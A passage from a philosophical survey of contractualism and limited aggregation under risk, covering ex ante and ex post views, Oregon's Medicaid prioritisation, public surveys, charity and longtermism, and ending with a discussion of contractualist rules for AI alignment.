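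Frick thinks ex post contractualists would have to let the trapped man die, because they would treat two expected deaths as two certain ones. Rüger answers that they can take the probabilities into account. The chance that the extra risk would kill at least two miners is only about 60%.

The ex ante view is harder to defend when the numbers are larger. With a thousand miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick admits that with enough miners we should let the trapped man die. He says this is because we also have reasons outside contractualism to promote people's well-being. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could use the same reasons to excuse their own theory's bad results. These reasons also don't help with the opaque boxes, where total well-being again favours letting one person die.

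Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, makes a more general objection to this solution. Suppose we can save either Ted or eight hundred people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. The ex ante view favours Ted, because each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. To get the right answer, Frick's reasons of well-being must allow the eight hundred deaths, but not headaches, to outweigh one death. We would therefore need a theory of limited aggregation under risk just to describe these reasons, and it isn't clear what the ex ante view would then add.

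John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more favourable to the ex ante view and thinks it captures many, though perhaps not all, of our intuitions about whether to help the people most at risk or save the greater number.

### Plans with several stages

A plan can improve everyone's prospects even though we couldn't justify its last stage to the people it harms. Suppose we select a few people at random and force them to undergo dangerous medical experiments that will benefit everyone else. The plan may be in everybody's interest before the selection, but afterwards we have to impose terrible hardship on people we can identify. Frick therefore proposes a Decomposition Test, under which each act in a plan must be justifiable to each person when we perform it, and the forced experiments fail this test.

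Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, applies the Decomposition Test to a story from the Second World War that its source couldn't vouch for. Pilots at an air base in the South Pacific had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would stay behind, and the other half would carry more bombs and too little fuel to return. Before the selection, each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to one in two, but the base rejected the plan. The test explains why, since somebody would have had to order particular pilots to fly to their deaths.

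But the test doesn't rule out exploiting people's ignorance. In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off, and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. The pilots of the empty planes will discover this at the target and fly home. Until then, as far as anyone can tell, each pilot has a 50% chance of survival, so the order to take off passes the test even though half the pilots are in planes that can't bring them back.

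The test also makes Frick's argument about Ann somewhat less appealing. If it is enough to tell a child's family that we did what was best for the child when we chose, a pilot might wonder why he can't have a plan that was best for him when the base chose it. Frick can answer that we must be able to justify what we do at every stage, not just the first. But then a plan may be wrong even if everyone it affects would have voted for it.

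### Speed limits and air travel

The ex post view has the opposite problem, because it seems to forbid many things we do every day. Norcross's speed limits are an example. Hardly anyone thinks countries must keep lowering their limits for as long as this would save a life.

An ex post contractualist can't easily explain why speed limits needn't be lower. Somebody will die because the limit is higher, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any driver's complaint about arriving late. The same reasoning would rule out large construction projects, which predictably kill a few workers, and air travel, which occasionally kills people on the ground.

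The ex ante view can justify the higher limit more easily, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience. Steuwer points out that not everyone who bears the risk gets the benefit, but this needn't be a problem. We may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this slightly endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip. Francis cites a figure of roughly one fatal injury per ten million US car journeys.

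Francis offers another example to show that we think differently about statistical deaths. By one estimate, outdoor air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making in-flight entertainment systems causes between 100 and 330 of these deaths a year. The calculation is very rough, but even if it is correct, few people would conclude that we must stop making the systems. If making them leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, we would be much more inclined to stop. So critics of aggregation may be able to answer Norcross even when the people at risk don't share in the benefit.

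In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm (2018) argues that the ex post view remains viable despite these difficulties. Steuwer interprets Holm as making people's complaints depend on how a risk turns out, and objects that this can't help us decide whether to take the risk.

The ex post view has an advantage once an accident has happened. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky activities. If a pedestrian had only a trivial complaint against our driving, and we drove carefully but hit them anyway, it isn't obvious why we owe them more than we owe someone hurt by a falling branch. Contractualists could perhaps justify a separate principle of compensation, but they would need to explain why a person's actual injury matters to that principle and not to whether we may drive.

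### Four ways to endanger California

We also need to know what an ex post complaint amounts to when it isn't certain that anyone will be harmed. Steuwer compares four cases, the first three from Otsuka. In each, we can avert a catastrophe in one of two ways. The first makes Bob Johnson lose a leg, and the second puts forty million Californians at risk, of whom one will die on average.

| Case | How Californians might die | Complaint of whoever fares worst |
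|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | A whole death |
| Wheel | A random wheel picks exactly one person to kill | A whole death |
| Guns | Each person faces a separate gun with a one-in-40-million chance of firing | 63% of a death |
| Gas | There is a one-in-40-million chance that a gas kills everyone | One 40-millionth of a death |

The last column multiplies the loss of the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, by the probability that it happens. Otsuka thinks we should sacrifice Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel. But if we use this method, Bob's complaint is much stronger than the complaint in Gas, so we should release the gas. The ex post view then treats the same average loss of life differently depending on whether the deaths would come singly or all at once. We could avoid this by adding up forty million tiny complaints,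 but then it is hard to see why we can't add up the complaints of the football viewers against Jones.

The ex post view can also make a policy's permissibility depend on who decides it. In another of Steuwer's examples, every Californian will lose a little finger unless a chemical is added to the water, but the chemical gives each of them an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. There is a 63% chance that someone in the state will die, but only about a 1% chance that someone in Santa Barbara County, with its 450,000 residents, will. So on the ex post view, it might be wrong for the state to add the chemical but permissible for each small county to add it, even though every resident would face the same risk.

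Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view based on objective chances, not on what we know. In Dust, someone is already certain to die if we release the dust, and Steuwer calls this person doomed. We don't know who it is, but we can still ask whether we could justify our choice to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", whose complaint is stronger than Bob's. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel spins, and Steuwer calls the eventual victim merely luckless. There is nobody to whom we would owe such a justification. Because each Californian faces only a tiny risk, we may save Bob's leg.

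This explains why we mustn't order the pilots to take off when half the planes can't return. It also means a vaccine may be permissible or not depending on whether its rare fatal reactions come from random mutations or from a gene that some people already have. Someone might object that if the laws of physics determine everything, all victims are doomed. Steuwer replies that objective chances can exist at the level of people and coins even if every particle's movement is determined. Nobody can choose to toss a coin with exactly the force that makes it land heads, and the history of the world described in terms of people and coins doesn't settle how the coin will land.

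I find this convincing about Dust, because losing a person's medical records doesn't remove their complaint. I find it less convincing about Wheel, because although being luckless may be fairer than being doomed, it seems odd that this matters more than the difference between a life and a leg. Steuwer also accepts that if the wheel killed ten people, we could still save Bob's leg, since each Californian's risk would be only one in four million. He adds that we may depart from contractualism when enough people would die, much as many deontologists think we may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe.

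Walen thinks that we should judge some risks ex ante and others ex post. Sometimes the people who might suffer have a duty to waive their complaints for the sake of others, so there is no conflict when we act, and we should judge ex ante. When there is a known conflict and nobody has such a duty, we should judge ex post. This view fits our intuitions about driving someone to hospital, but it depends largely on an account of which risks people have a duty to accept.

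### Limited aggregation under risk

Voorhoeve's principle of adding up only relevant claims assumes that we know what each person stands to lose. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* describes three judgments that we must reconcile to extend the principle to risk. The first is that saving a life is more important than preventing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, we should prevent enough headaches rather than a small enough risk of death. The third is that it still seems permissible to make such choices repeatedly, although someone will eventually die. Lazar's solution combines ex ante and ex post claims.

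Steuwer argues that the ex post part is hard to make sense of. Suppose we can either rescue Anne from a mine or cure a large number of sore throats, and there is a 1% chance that Anne is already dead. We might consider each possibility separately, decide which claims are relevant in it, and then add up the relevant claims, weighted by probability. The sore throats don't count if Anne is alive, but they do if she is dead, because then nothing competes with them. Suppose a sore throat has a strength of 0.01 on the invented scale, where a death has 100. After weighting, Anne's claim has a strength of 99 and each sore throat 0.0001, so 990,001 sore throats outweigh a 99% chance of saving her life.

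We could instead compare claims across all the possibilities, so that the sore throats never count if Anne might be alive. But then even a tiny chance that she is alive would prevent us from relieving any number of people's chronic pain, assuming that such pain isn't relevant to a death. Discounting claims for probability before comparing them creates a different problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, and we don't know which. Each person then has only a 0.005% chance of being alive, so each claim may be too weak to exclude the sore throats, although a 50% chance of saving one known person would exclude them.

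Francis starts from a different case, Deaths vs Risks of Death. A hundred Texans will certainly die unless we help them, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die unless we help them instead. Helping the New Yorkers would save eight hundred lives on average. But the ex ante view favours the Texans because each New Yorker's risk is tiny, and the usual ex post view does too because it is very unlikely that any New Yorker will die. Emma Curran argues that people in the far future likewise have extremely weak claims on both views.

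Francis thinks we should help the New Yorkers, and argues as follows:

1. We should save eight hundred New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick, rather than save Ted.
2. So a New Yorker's claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death must be relevant to a claim against certain death.
3. Whether one person's claim is relevant can't depend on how many other people's claims we could satisfy along with it.
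4. So the New Yorkers' claims are still relevant if they will all live or die together.

Francis therefore separates what makes a claim count from how much it counts. A claim against a small risk of death is serious enough to count against a certain death, because the person might die. But we weight the claim by the probability of death, and we also use this lower figure to decide whether it excludes anyone else's claim. On the invented scale, each New Yorker's claim adds 0.01, but together their claims total 80,000, compared with 10,000 for the Texans.

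This is the most plausible way to let statistical deaths count against identified ones, but it doesn't protect statistical victims from being outweighed by trivial harms. Suppose we can either prevent the death of one Californian, who will be chosen at random, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No Californian has a strong enough claim to exclude the migraines, so enough migraines outweigh the death. Joe Horton finds it bizarre that we should spare the Texans while refusing to let any number of migraines outweigh the death of someone we can name. Francis accepts the result and uses the in-flight entertainment systems to make it more believable. Rüger's opaque boxes remain a problem, since Francis's view also implies that we should let one hostage die to spare the others.

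### What the views permit

The views disagree about the policy that saves one identified person by endangering a million others, but the disagreement depends on how the risk arises. The table covers the original case and two variations, on the assumption that we can't find out who will die.

| View | Independent random risks of one in a million | One of the million is already certain to die | Independent random risks of one in 10,000 |
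|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (Frick) | Save the one | Save the one | Save the one, unless reasons of well-being outweigh this |
| Ex post, discounted for probability | Save the one | Tie | Protect the million, if numbers break ties |
| Objective chances (Steuwer) | Save the one | Tie | Save the one, unless a hundred deaths are a catastrophe |
| Separate tests of relevance and weight (Francis) | Tie | Tie | Protect the million |

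In the original case, ex post contractualists can favour the identified person because a 63% chance that someone will die gives a weaker complaint than a certain death. They may reach a different verdict if they also count the second person who might die, the third, and so on. The chances of at least one, two and three deaths are about 63%, 26% and 8%, and the whole series adds up to exactly one death, which ties with the identified person's certain death. But with a relevance threshold of 20%, only the first two chances count. They add up to about 90% of a death, so we should still save the identified person.

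Walen's answer depends on whether each of the million has a duty to accept the risk. It seems reasonable to expect someone to accept a one-in-a-million risk to save a stranger's life, in which case we can judge the original policy ex ante and save the one. But if people also have a duty to accept a one-in-10,000 risk, we would have to save the one even though about a hundred others would die. To avoid this result, Walen would have to let a person's duty to accept a risk depend on how many others face it.

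## Health budgets, charity and future generations

Health services decide which treatments to fund before they know who will need them, and often must choose between cheap treatments for many people and expensive ones for a few. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes one state's attempt to make these choices in public. In 1987, seven-year-old Coby Howard died after Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. In 1989 the state set up a commission to rank treatments by importance, so that legislators could fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

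### Oregon's list

The commission's first list, released in May 1990, ranked about 2,000 procedures using a formula that compared a treatment's cost with how much it improved health. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman explain that all the commissioners found the result unacceptable because very cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Perry and Hotze mention that the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendix surgery.

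Ranking treatments by benefit divided by cost adds up benefits across people, because a cheaper treatment can reach more patients for the same money. Suppose that, on an invented scale, saving someone from appendicitis is worth 100 and capping a tooth is worth 1.1, and that the surgery costs a hundred times as much as the cap. The price of one operation would then buy 100 caps, worth 110 in total, so the caps rank higher.

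If a claim counted only when it was at least 20% as strong as the strongest competing claim, tooth caps would not count against appendicitis, however cheap they were. But the rule wouldn't always put life-saving treatments first. If the state could save four people's legs for the price of one appendix operation, the legs would still take priority, because their combined value is 120 and a life's is 100. The rule also gives little protection to patients whose only treatment is unlikely to work. If we discount claims for probability, a 5% chance of surviving is worth only 5. A tooth cap is 22% as strong as that, so it counts again, and five caps outweigh the patient's chance.

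A health budget also has to deal with all its claims at once. Someone will nearly always be dying for lack of a treatment that the state can't afford, so if we compare every claim with the strongest unmet claim, the state may never be allowed to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, discusses a Dutch advisory council's proposal that would have a similar effect. The council suggested ending public funding for ailments that impose only a small burden on people who are otherwise well, who could still pay for treatment themselves. The suggested cut-off was a tenth of the burden of death, measured over a year. This rule is easy to administer, but it denies funding for minor ailments even when the money wouldn't otherwise save anyone, and the freedom to pay is of little use to people on Medicaid.

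Oregon's commission gave up the formula and ranked seventeen broad categories of treatment instead. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery came first, while most treatments for non-fatal conditions were tenth or lower. The commissioners then moved individual treatments by hand. These categories go further than a relevance rule, because an acute fatal condition comes before a chronic non-fatal one however many people have the chronic condition. They fit the common verdict on Life vs Headaches better than the one on Life vs Paraplegias. In a revised method from 2006, the commission scored treatments by their category, their effects on health and how well they worked. Cost only broke ties, and the score didn't depend on how many patients had the condition.

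Philosophers should be careful about treating the 1990 list as a test of cost-effectiveness. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared it with published estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, or practically no relationship. The correlation was +0.39 for the 1991 list, compiled after the commission had abandoned the formula. So a more accurate calculation might have put appendix surgery well above tooth caps. The commissioners did also object in principle that the formula couldn't take account of how important it was to treat a condition in the first place. But we can't tell from their reaction what they would have thought of a ranking based on good data.

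It is also unclear whether they were responding to the size of the loss or to its urgency. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* connects the reordering of Oregon's list with what the ethicist Albert Jonsen called the rule of rescue, the feeling that we must save people who are about to die. A relevance rule treats someone who will die tonight the same as someone who will lose just as many years by dying later.

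The list saved less money than the controversy might suggest. DiPrete and Coffman give an estimate that the treatments Oregon funded cost about 90% as much as the entire list would have. In 2022, state and federal officials agreed to remove the list, but according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), six of the eleven members of a state work group voted to keep it if that was legal.

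### What the public thinks

Philosophers have better grounds for calling their verdicts common if most people share the commissioners' reaction. In *Playing with Trolleys*, Kelman and Kreps (2014) asked subjects when it is permissible to make some people worse off so that others can gain more. In one case, someone could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several. In another, they could stop it by pushing a man off a bridge. Subjects typically thought pushing the man was forbidden, but rarely thought there was an unqualified duty to divert the trolley. Whether they thought diverting it was even permissible depended partly on whether it would harm relatives or identifiable people.

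This doesn't clearly support Taurek, because diverting the trolley kills someone, and people may be reluctant to require that even if they think numbers count. The cases also can't show whether small benefits add up, since everyone in danger stands to lose their life.

In *Partial Aggregation: What the People Think*, Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff tested this more directly in three experiments with Americans. For the first, they recruited 127 people online and kept the answers of the 77 who passed their checks. A hospital manager could open an operating room that would treat either ten patients per quarter with one condition or a larger number with a less serious one. Participants could say how many patients in the second group would be enough to justify treating them instead, or that no number would be. The conditions were appendicitis, which would be fatal without treatment; a benign growth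 around the brain that causes constant headaches; a damaged knee; and a small cyst on the hand that hurts mildly once a month.

| More serious condition | Less serious condition | "No number" |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Brain growth | 68% |
| Appendicitis | Damaged knee | 82% |
| Appendicitis | Cyst | 94% |
| Brain growth | Damaged knee | 56% |
| Brain growth | Cyst | 82% |
| Damaged knee | Cyst | 86% |

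Of the participants, 3% gave a number in every comparison, 39% in none, and 58% in only some. Kneer and Viehoff interpret the 58% result as support for limited aggregation.

The result for appendicitis and cysts strongly supports the common verdict on Life vs Headaches. But the results give much less support to the verdict on Life vs Paraplegias. Two-thirds of participants wouldn't let any number of people with constant, often severe headaches outweigh ten deaths, and someone could belong to the 58% just by letting enough damaged knees outweigh brain growths. More than half refused to do even that, although participants rated those two conditions as fairly close in severity. Some of them may have chosen "no number" because they disliked making the trade-off, or because it was easier than thinking of a number. If so, the 94% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems.

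The second experiment, with 109 participants, was about ties. Sally has enough antidote to save one of two women from a snake bite. If she saves Ms Jones, she can also cure Mr Jones's mild headache. About 55% of participants said Sally should toss a coin. When Mr Jones would otherwise have a mild headache every week, only 22% said she should toss a coin, and 67% said she should save Ms Jones.

Kneer and Viehoff take the first result as evidence against theories that let a trivial benefit break a tie between two lives. The second result seems to fit Hart's view that a loss can be relevant to someone's chance of being saved without being relevant to their life. Most of the 67% probably wouldn't let someone die to spare other people a mild weekly headache, however many people had one, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't ask them.

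The third experiment tested Voorhoeve's explanation of relevance. Of 138 participants, 66% said that a hospital should save one patient per quarter from a fatal head injury rather than save any number of severed fingers. Participants then said how much they would be morally required to sacrifice to rescue someone from a burning building. If Voorhoeve is right, people who think they may keep a finger rather than save a life should let fingers count against a life. Yet 41% of those who refused to add up fingers indicated that they were not morally required to lose a finger in the rescue.

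Kneer and Viehoff say that this doesn't refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about which views are correct, not what the public believes. Their data also count against him less than this figure suggests. Among people who were willing to add up fingers, about 60% put the limit below the loss of a finger. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction he would predict, although two other tests of the relationship narrowly missed significance.

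Earlier surveys gave less consistent results. Kneer and Viehoff cite three in which roughly a third of people refused to let moderate harms outweigh severe ones, and another in which over half refused. Some of these surveys sampled unrepresentative groups, such as economics students, or asked how many cures would provide the same benefit rather than what someone should do. Luptakova and Voorhoeve, in *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?*, point out that many thinkers have challenged unlimited aggregation, but that there is little evidence about what the public thinks of it.

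The evidence so far suggests that few people accept unlimited aggregation, but whether most people accept both of the verdicts that limited aggregation is meant to reconcile is much less clear. Even a large majority might be mistaken. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, offers one explanation of the public's view that would discredit it and another that would vindicate it, and thinks we need moral argument as well as better surveys to decide between them.

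### Which charities contractualists should support

Donors face similar choices, usually without knowing whom they will help. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay published in 2023 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers what contractualism implies about them. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets that protect people from mosquitoes. The main argument is roughly as follows:

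1. Contractualist donors should compare people's claims one at a time, without adding them up.
2. A person's claim is stronger the more a donation would improve that person's prospects.
3. Bednets improve people's prospects much more than efforts to prevent human extinction do.
4. So contractualist donors should prefer AMF to those efforts, even if the efforts would do more good in total on average.

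For example, suppose a bednet reduces a child's risk of dying by three in a thousand, while a donation to prevent a catastrophe reduces each person's risk by five in ten million. The child's claim is then 6,000 times as strong as any one person's claim to protection from the catastrophe.

But the same reasoning counts against AMF when the alternative is a certain rescue. Suppose a donor can pay for either 100,000 bednets or one extremely expensive operation that is sure to save a particular patient. The nets would save about 300 children, but no child has a claim even a hundredth as strong as the patient's. If we compare prospects one person at a time, we should pay for the operation.

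The essay tries to give weight to the number of people helped by extending the tiebreaker argument. Suppose we can save either Nora's life or a group of people from paraplegia. If the group has only one person, we should save Nora. If a second person joins, they can complain that we are acting as though they weren't there, so we have to respond to their presence, perhaps by holding a lottery that heavily favours Nora. As more people join, our response has to shift further towards the group, until we have to save them outright. The essay applies similar reasoning to risk, so that a 90% chance of saving two people can take priority over the certainty of saving one.

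Critics reply that saving Nora doesn't ignore the second person, because we consider that person's claim and find it weaker than hers. This seems right, since Christine's complaint in the original argument depended on Alan's and Bob's claims being tied. The extended argument also has no obvious stopping point. If each new person has to move us closer to helping the group, enough people with headaches could outweigh Nora's life, and enough tiny reductions in the risk of extinction could outweigh AMF's bednets.

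Contractualists can make a better case for AMF by judging complaints ex post. Malaria infections among children who live far apart are largely independent, so donors can be almost certain that 100,000 nets will save many children's lives. Without the nets, each of these children would lose as much as the patient who needs the operation, so contractualists who let numbers count among equal claims can choose the nets. A donation to prevent extinction, by contrast, will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone lives or dies.

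### Far-off catastrophes

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) develops this contrast into an argument against longtermism, the view that we should give priority to improving the very far future. Longtermists point out that an enormous number of people may be yet to come. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion or more, on what they call a very conservative estimate. Even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects would therefore add up to a huge benefit. Curran thinks this gives us little reason to act if we are sceptical about adding up claims.

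In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving fifty lives on average, forty more than the treatment.

Judged ex ante, the ten patients have far stronger claims than anyone else. Curran uses a version of Voorhoeve's test to show that limited aggregation doesn't change this. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong not to help. So a tiny risk of death, like a headache, seems to be irrelevant when compared with someone else's near-certain death, and we can't add up 100 million such risks.

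Judging ex post would help longtermists if each citizen's risk were independent. Arthur could then expect about a hundred deaths without the research and fifty with it, and could justify letting the ten patients die by appealing to the people he would save. But in a catastrophe everyone dies together, so no outcome involves exactly fifty deaths, and almost certainly nobody will die whatever Arthur does. Each potential victim has a complaint about losing their life, discounted by multiplying it by a probability of five in ten million. Curran concludes that these complaints are also too weak to count.

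Curran assumes that people who don't yet exist can have claims on us, and argues that these claims are weak only because we have so little control over what will happen to them. So longtermists can't strengthen the claims by pointing out that some risks to humanity are large, since the claims depend on how much we can reduce those risks. Curran allows some exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, which may be quite likely to benefit future people. If those people will be very badly off, giving them priority might also strengthen their claims.

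Another solution, which Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran, is to decide whether a claim is relevant before discounting it for probability. A possible death in a catastrophe would then be relevant to a patient's death, and the discounted claims of 100 million people could outweigh those of the ten. Curran answers with the case of a new flight path over an island where one person lives. The route would save passengers a lot of time but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on the islander. If we treated that risk as a death when judging relevance, we could never allow the route, however many passengers it would help.

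This is a good objection to treating a small risk as a death for every purpose, but it doesn't affect Francis's view. On that view, a small risk of death can count against a certain death without excluding lesser claims, so the islander's tiny risk doesn't stop us from considering the passengers' convenience. In Arthur's case, each citizen's claim adds only 0.00005 on the invented scale, but together the claims total 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the patients, so Arthur should fund the research.

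Contractualists could also reply that they assess principles, not single donations. If everyone who might need treatment also faces the catastrophe, a principle that puts prevention first may improve each person's prospects, as saving the larger group did for Taurek's islanders. But the interests of today's patients and people living a thousand years from now still conflict when we compare principles, because neither group gains from the help we give the other.

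Longtermists can instead say that the argument's conclusion shows what is wrong with refusing to add up claims. Curran admits that the reasoning might also rule out measures against natural disasters today. Suppose each of 10,000 towns can either treat ten dying patients or strengthen a dam. Strengthening the dam would lower the chance of a flood by 0.1 percentage points, and a flood would kill 50,000 people. In any one town, strengthening the dam will almost certainly make no difference. But if every town treats its patients, the towns will save 100,000 people, and about ten extra floods will kill about 500,000.

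Curran could say that a national government should strengthen the dams, because it can expect to save real people. But then each town would be right to make a choice that the government would be right to forbid, although the risks are the same. Steuwer's example of the chemical in California's water raised a similar problem for the ex post view.

Curran thinks a plausible theory should require us to stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers would be late, and should at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. Curran suspects that no theory can consistently do both, but doesn't claim that we have to side with the sceptics. Francis's view seems to do both, because the man's near-certain death keeps the delays from counting, while small risks of death still count. But it also lets enough migraines outweigh a statistical death, which many people who would stop the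 train will find hard to accept.

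## Whether an AI system should justify its choices to each person

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values. When a system affects many people who want different things, its designers must decide whose wishes should prevail. The usual method is to collect people's preferences and satisfy as many as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and developers train it to give answers like the preferred ones. Developers usually pool many people's comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that this sidesteps the question of which rule to use for combining them.

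Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that alignment means satisfying everyone's preferences in aggregate. They think each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and that these norms should be "justified to each stakeholder, on grounds that none can reasonably reject". If most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, adding up their answers would lead us to build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we might instead give copyright holders a veto, and they cite Scanlon in support.

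Scanlon's test gives each person less power than a veto would, because a copyright holder could reasonably reject the chatbot only if nobody had a stronger objection to doing without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, to cover Rawls, Scanlon and theories on which self-interested people bargain for mutual advantage. They leave open which of these best describes a fair agreement. They suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept when people don't actually agree. They also note that we often don't need a shared norm if a system affects only its own user.

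Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make a similar complaint in *A Matter of Principle?* about two other proposals, that AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither proposal adequately addresses the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. But a programmer who agrees still needs a rule for comparing people's objections.

### Proposals for programming it

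The simplest method is to put the instruction in a prompt for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *OMIT the Action* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to consider which action it could justify to everyone affected, and not to appeal directly to aggregate utility. The prompt doesn't explain how to tell whose objection is strongest, so the model has to determine that.

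Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a more precise proposal in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Their ideal is the agreement that rational, fully informed people would reach by bargaining. They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by the Nash product, which multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Finding the ideal agreement usually takes too many resources, so the system chooses among less demanding methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. It should pick the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. In a footnote, Levine, Franklin and colleagues say that Scanlon's test could replace mutual benefit.

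One study prompted four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but generated the most text, while models that followed rules did badly on the hard cases. Models that first chose a method came in between.

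This shows that prompts can get a model to save effort on easy cases, but it doesn't test what a system should do when people's interests conflict. In the hard cases, the correct answer leaves nobody worse off, so a utilitarian would presumably give it too. The answer key is also the paper's own, and its standard is a simulated bargain.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, stay closer to Scanlon. They use a formal system for building and comparing arguments, in which each argument normally gives one person's reason for or against an action. Each reason is weighted by how strongly that person thinks the action promotes or violates some value. The system discards reasons below a threshold and follows the weightiest one left, however many reasons oppose it.

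In one example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy gives a reason of weight 3 against telling. Telling would let the partner make better-informed choices, which gives a reason of weight 2 in favour. So the assistant keeps the secret, and it would do so even if ten people each had a reason of weight 2 to be told.

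When opposing reasons have equal weight, each defeats the other and the system reaches no verdict, as would happen in Life vs Lives. The system also takes the weights from the people concerned, who could exaggerate to get their way, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit. Scanlon avoids this by considering the reasons that anyone in a person's position would have. The framework applies that idea to the choice of values, such as privacy, but not to the weights. In practice, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to assign the weights or infer them from context.

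*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models contractualism differently again. Its model adds up each person's well-being over time and chooses the action that makes the lowest total as high as possible. This respects the individualist restriction, but it is a form of maximin, not minimax complaint. The paper describes its models of ethical theories as caricatures. It mainly examines how a reasoner with limited computing power should divide that power between representing more people and following consequences further ahead.

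To save computation, a system may treat several people as a single unit. In one example, a content moderator who groups a well-connected user with two extremists can't sanction the extremists without also sanctioning that user. Grouping people this way loses accuracy, and a contractualist would also object that a reason for sanctioning the group may not be a reason for sanctioning the well-connected user.

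### Four rules and four choices

These proposals can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose an AI system has four options, and the numbers are the gains for each of three people under each option. A person's complaint against an option is again the difference between what they would gain under it and the most they could gain under any option.

| Option | Gains | Sum | Product | Smallest gain | Largest complaint |
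|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 6, 6, 4 | 16 | **144** | 4 | 4 |
| R | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** | 5 |
| S | 9, 7, 2 | 18 | 126 | 2 | **3** |

A utilitarian system would choose P, one that maximised the Nash product would choose Q, and one that maximised the smallest gain would choose R. A system that minimised the largest complaint (minimax complaint) would choose S.

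Computer scientists often treat the sum, the product and the minimum as special cases of one formula, with a parameter for aversion to inequality. In *When to Ask a Question* (2026), for example, the formula gives the sum when the parameter is 0, the product at 1 and the minimum at infinity. No value of the parameter selects S, because the formula scores each option only by the gains it provides, while complaints against an option also depend on the alternatives.

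Of the four rules, minimax complaint is closest to Scanlon's contractualism, since it asks what each person could object to and never combines their objections. But contractualists disagree about what to compare an option with, and about whether worse-off people have stronger objections. If everyone starts from zero and we give priority to the worse off by using square roots, as in the case of the park and the wall, the results are:

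| How we measure objections | By the size of the loss | With priority for the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two options at a time | P | R |
| Comparing each option with the best each person could get | S | Q |

So people who all accept the individualist restriction could choose any of the four options. If we compare two options at a time and consider only losses, we even choose the same option as the utilitarian. A developer who promises to build a contractualist AI system has therefore told us very little about what it will do.

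The Nash product is further from Scanlon's view than its use by contractualists suggests. Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so it is a way of adding up benefits that gives extra weight to people who gain little. Suppose someone in good health counts as 100, someone with a headache as 99, and someone who dies as 1. It takes 100 headaches to outweigh a death if we use the sum, and 459 if we use the product. With a milder headache the number would be larger but still finite.

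The product also depends heavily on where we put zero. If Alan, Bob and Christine will all die without our help, and we can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine, someone gains nothing whichever we choose. The product of the gains is zero both times, so we can't use it to decide whom to save.

### What people and language models choose

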